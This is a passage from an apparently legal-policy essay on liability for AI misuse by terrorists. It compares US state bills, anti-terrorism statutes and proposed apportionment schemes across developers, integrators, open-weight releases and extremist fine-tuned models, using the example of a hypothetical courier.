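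By contrast, the failed Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have required intent or recklessness only for the largest disasters. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", according to Munis. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that had produced a safety protocol could also have met the bill's publication requirements by promising to follow the EU's safety rules or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

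Rhode Island legislators have proposed strict liability more broadly, for injuries to people who were not using the AI system. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, supported the idea on the principle that victims should have a remedy when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have given developers a defense if the system had merely failed at its task in a way that would not be negligent or criminal for an adult human. *H 8052* (2026) contains a similar defense but makes it absolute, so it would also defeat claims under existing law.

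The 2025 proposal would have imposed strict liability for AI, but it would not have helped the courier's victims. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, developers would not have been liable for harm that a user caused intentionally. That exception is sensible, since without it a translation service could owe damages for every crime its customers discussed in another language. But a strict liability law with this exception does nothing for the victims of terrorists who use AI.

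Lyons (2025) objects in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special rules for AI will discourage people from using it and favor large companies over start-ups and nonprofits. The objection has some force against strict liability for everyday harms but less against a rule limited to disasters, because a start-up whose model could help kill thousands should arguably not operate without insurance.

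### Integrators, open weights and tuned models

So far the courier has used a service whose operator also built the model. The results change if he gets the same help another way.

| Company | What it usually knows about the courier | What would make it guilty under 2339B | Main obstacle for the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own service | His account and messages | Recognizing him and continuing to serve him | Weak link to the attack |
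| Integrator | His name and payments, perhaps his messages | The same | The same |
| Developer behind an integrator | At most, messages without a name | Learning who he is and continuing to answer | Weak link and greater distance |
| Developer of open weights | Nothing | Helping him directly, knowing who he is | Other models could have done the same |
| Firm that tunes a model for extremists | That many of its customers are extremists | Serving someone it knows acts for the group | Proving that its model helped the attackers |

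Suppose the courier uses a travel agency's booking assistant, which runs on another company's model. The agency has his name and card details, so its compliance officer may recognize him from a sanctions list. The developer may see only an anonymous question about trains. If the officer recognizes him and the agency keeps serving him, the agency is guilty under 2339B, but the developer is not, because it does not know who he is. The developer becomes guilty too if the agency or the FBI tells it who he is and it keeps answering. Either company could face civil sanctions penalties, which require no knowledge.

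A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would let victims of a defective AI model hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each paying a share based on its contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts in which a leading developer shifts its liability to other businesses, so the travel agency could not lose its protection by clicking "accept" on the developer's terms. The families would still have to show that the model was defective, and producing a good translation is not obviously a defect.

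If the courier runs a downloaded model on his own laptop, the developer never hears of him, so a prosecution under 2339B or a JASTA suit would almost certainly fail. A negligence claim over the release would fail too, because many other models could have translated the message. Causation would be easier to prove if the model gave rare and dangerous help that other models refused.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, an open-weight developer would remain the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Removing a model's refusals is a substantial change, but people do it to open models so often that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

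A firm that trains a model on Islamic State sermons and sells it to the group's admirers seems the most blameworthy. The tailoring is evidence that the firm was not indifferent, and under Mentzer's scale knowledge would probably be enough. But sales to admirers who have no contact with the group may fall outside Section 2339B, especially in the Second Circuit after *Ullah*. JASTA would rarely cover an attack by a customer who acted alone.

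If the firm knowingly sold the courier a subscription, it would be guilty under 2339B. The families would still have to show that the subscription helped the Lisbon attackers, or that the firm supported the group so pervasively that it assisted every attack. If the firm designed the model to help customers commit killings covered by 2339A, prosecutors could use that section even if the customers belonged to no listed group.

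The developer of the original model would be much less likely to be held liable than the firm that tuned it. Ayres and Balkin would give the companies that pretrain, fine-tune and host a model separate duties based on their roles. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts map how the companies, users and AI systems interacted and divide the blame accordingly. Under either approach, the original developer might be liable for releasing a model with weak safeguards, but not for the sermons the other firm added.
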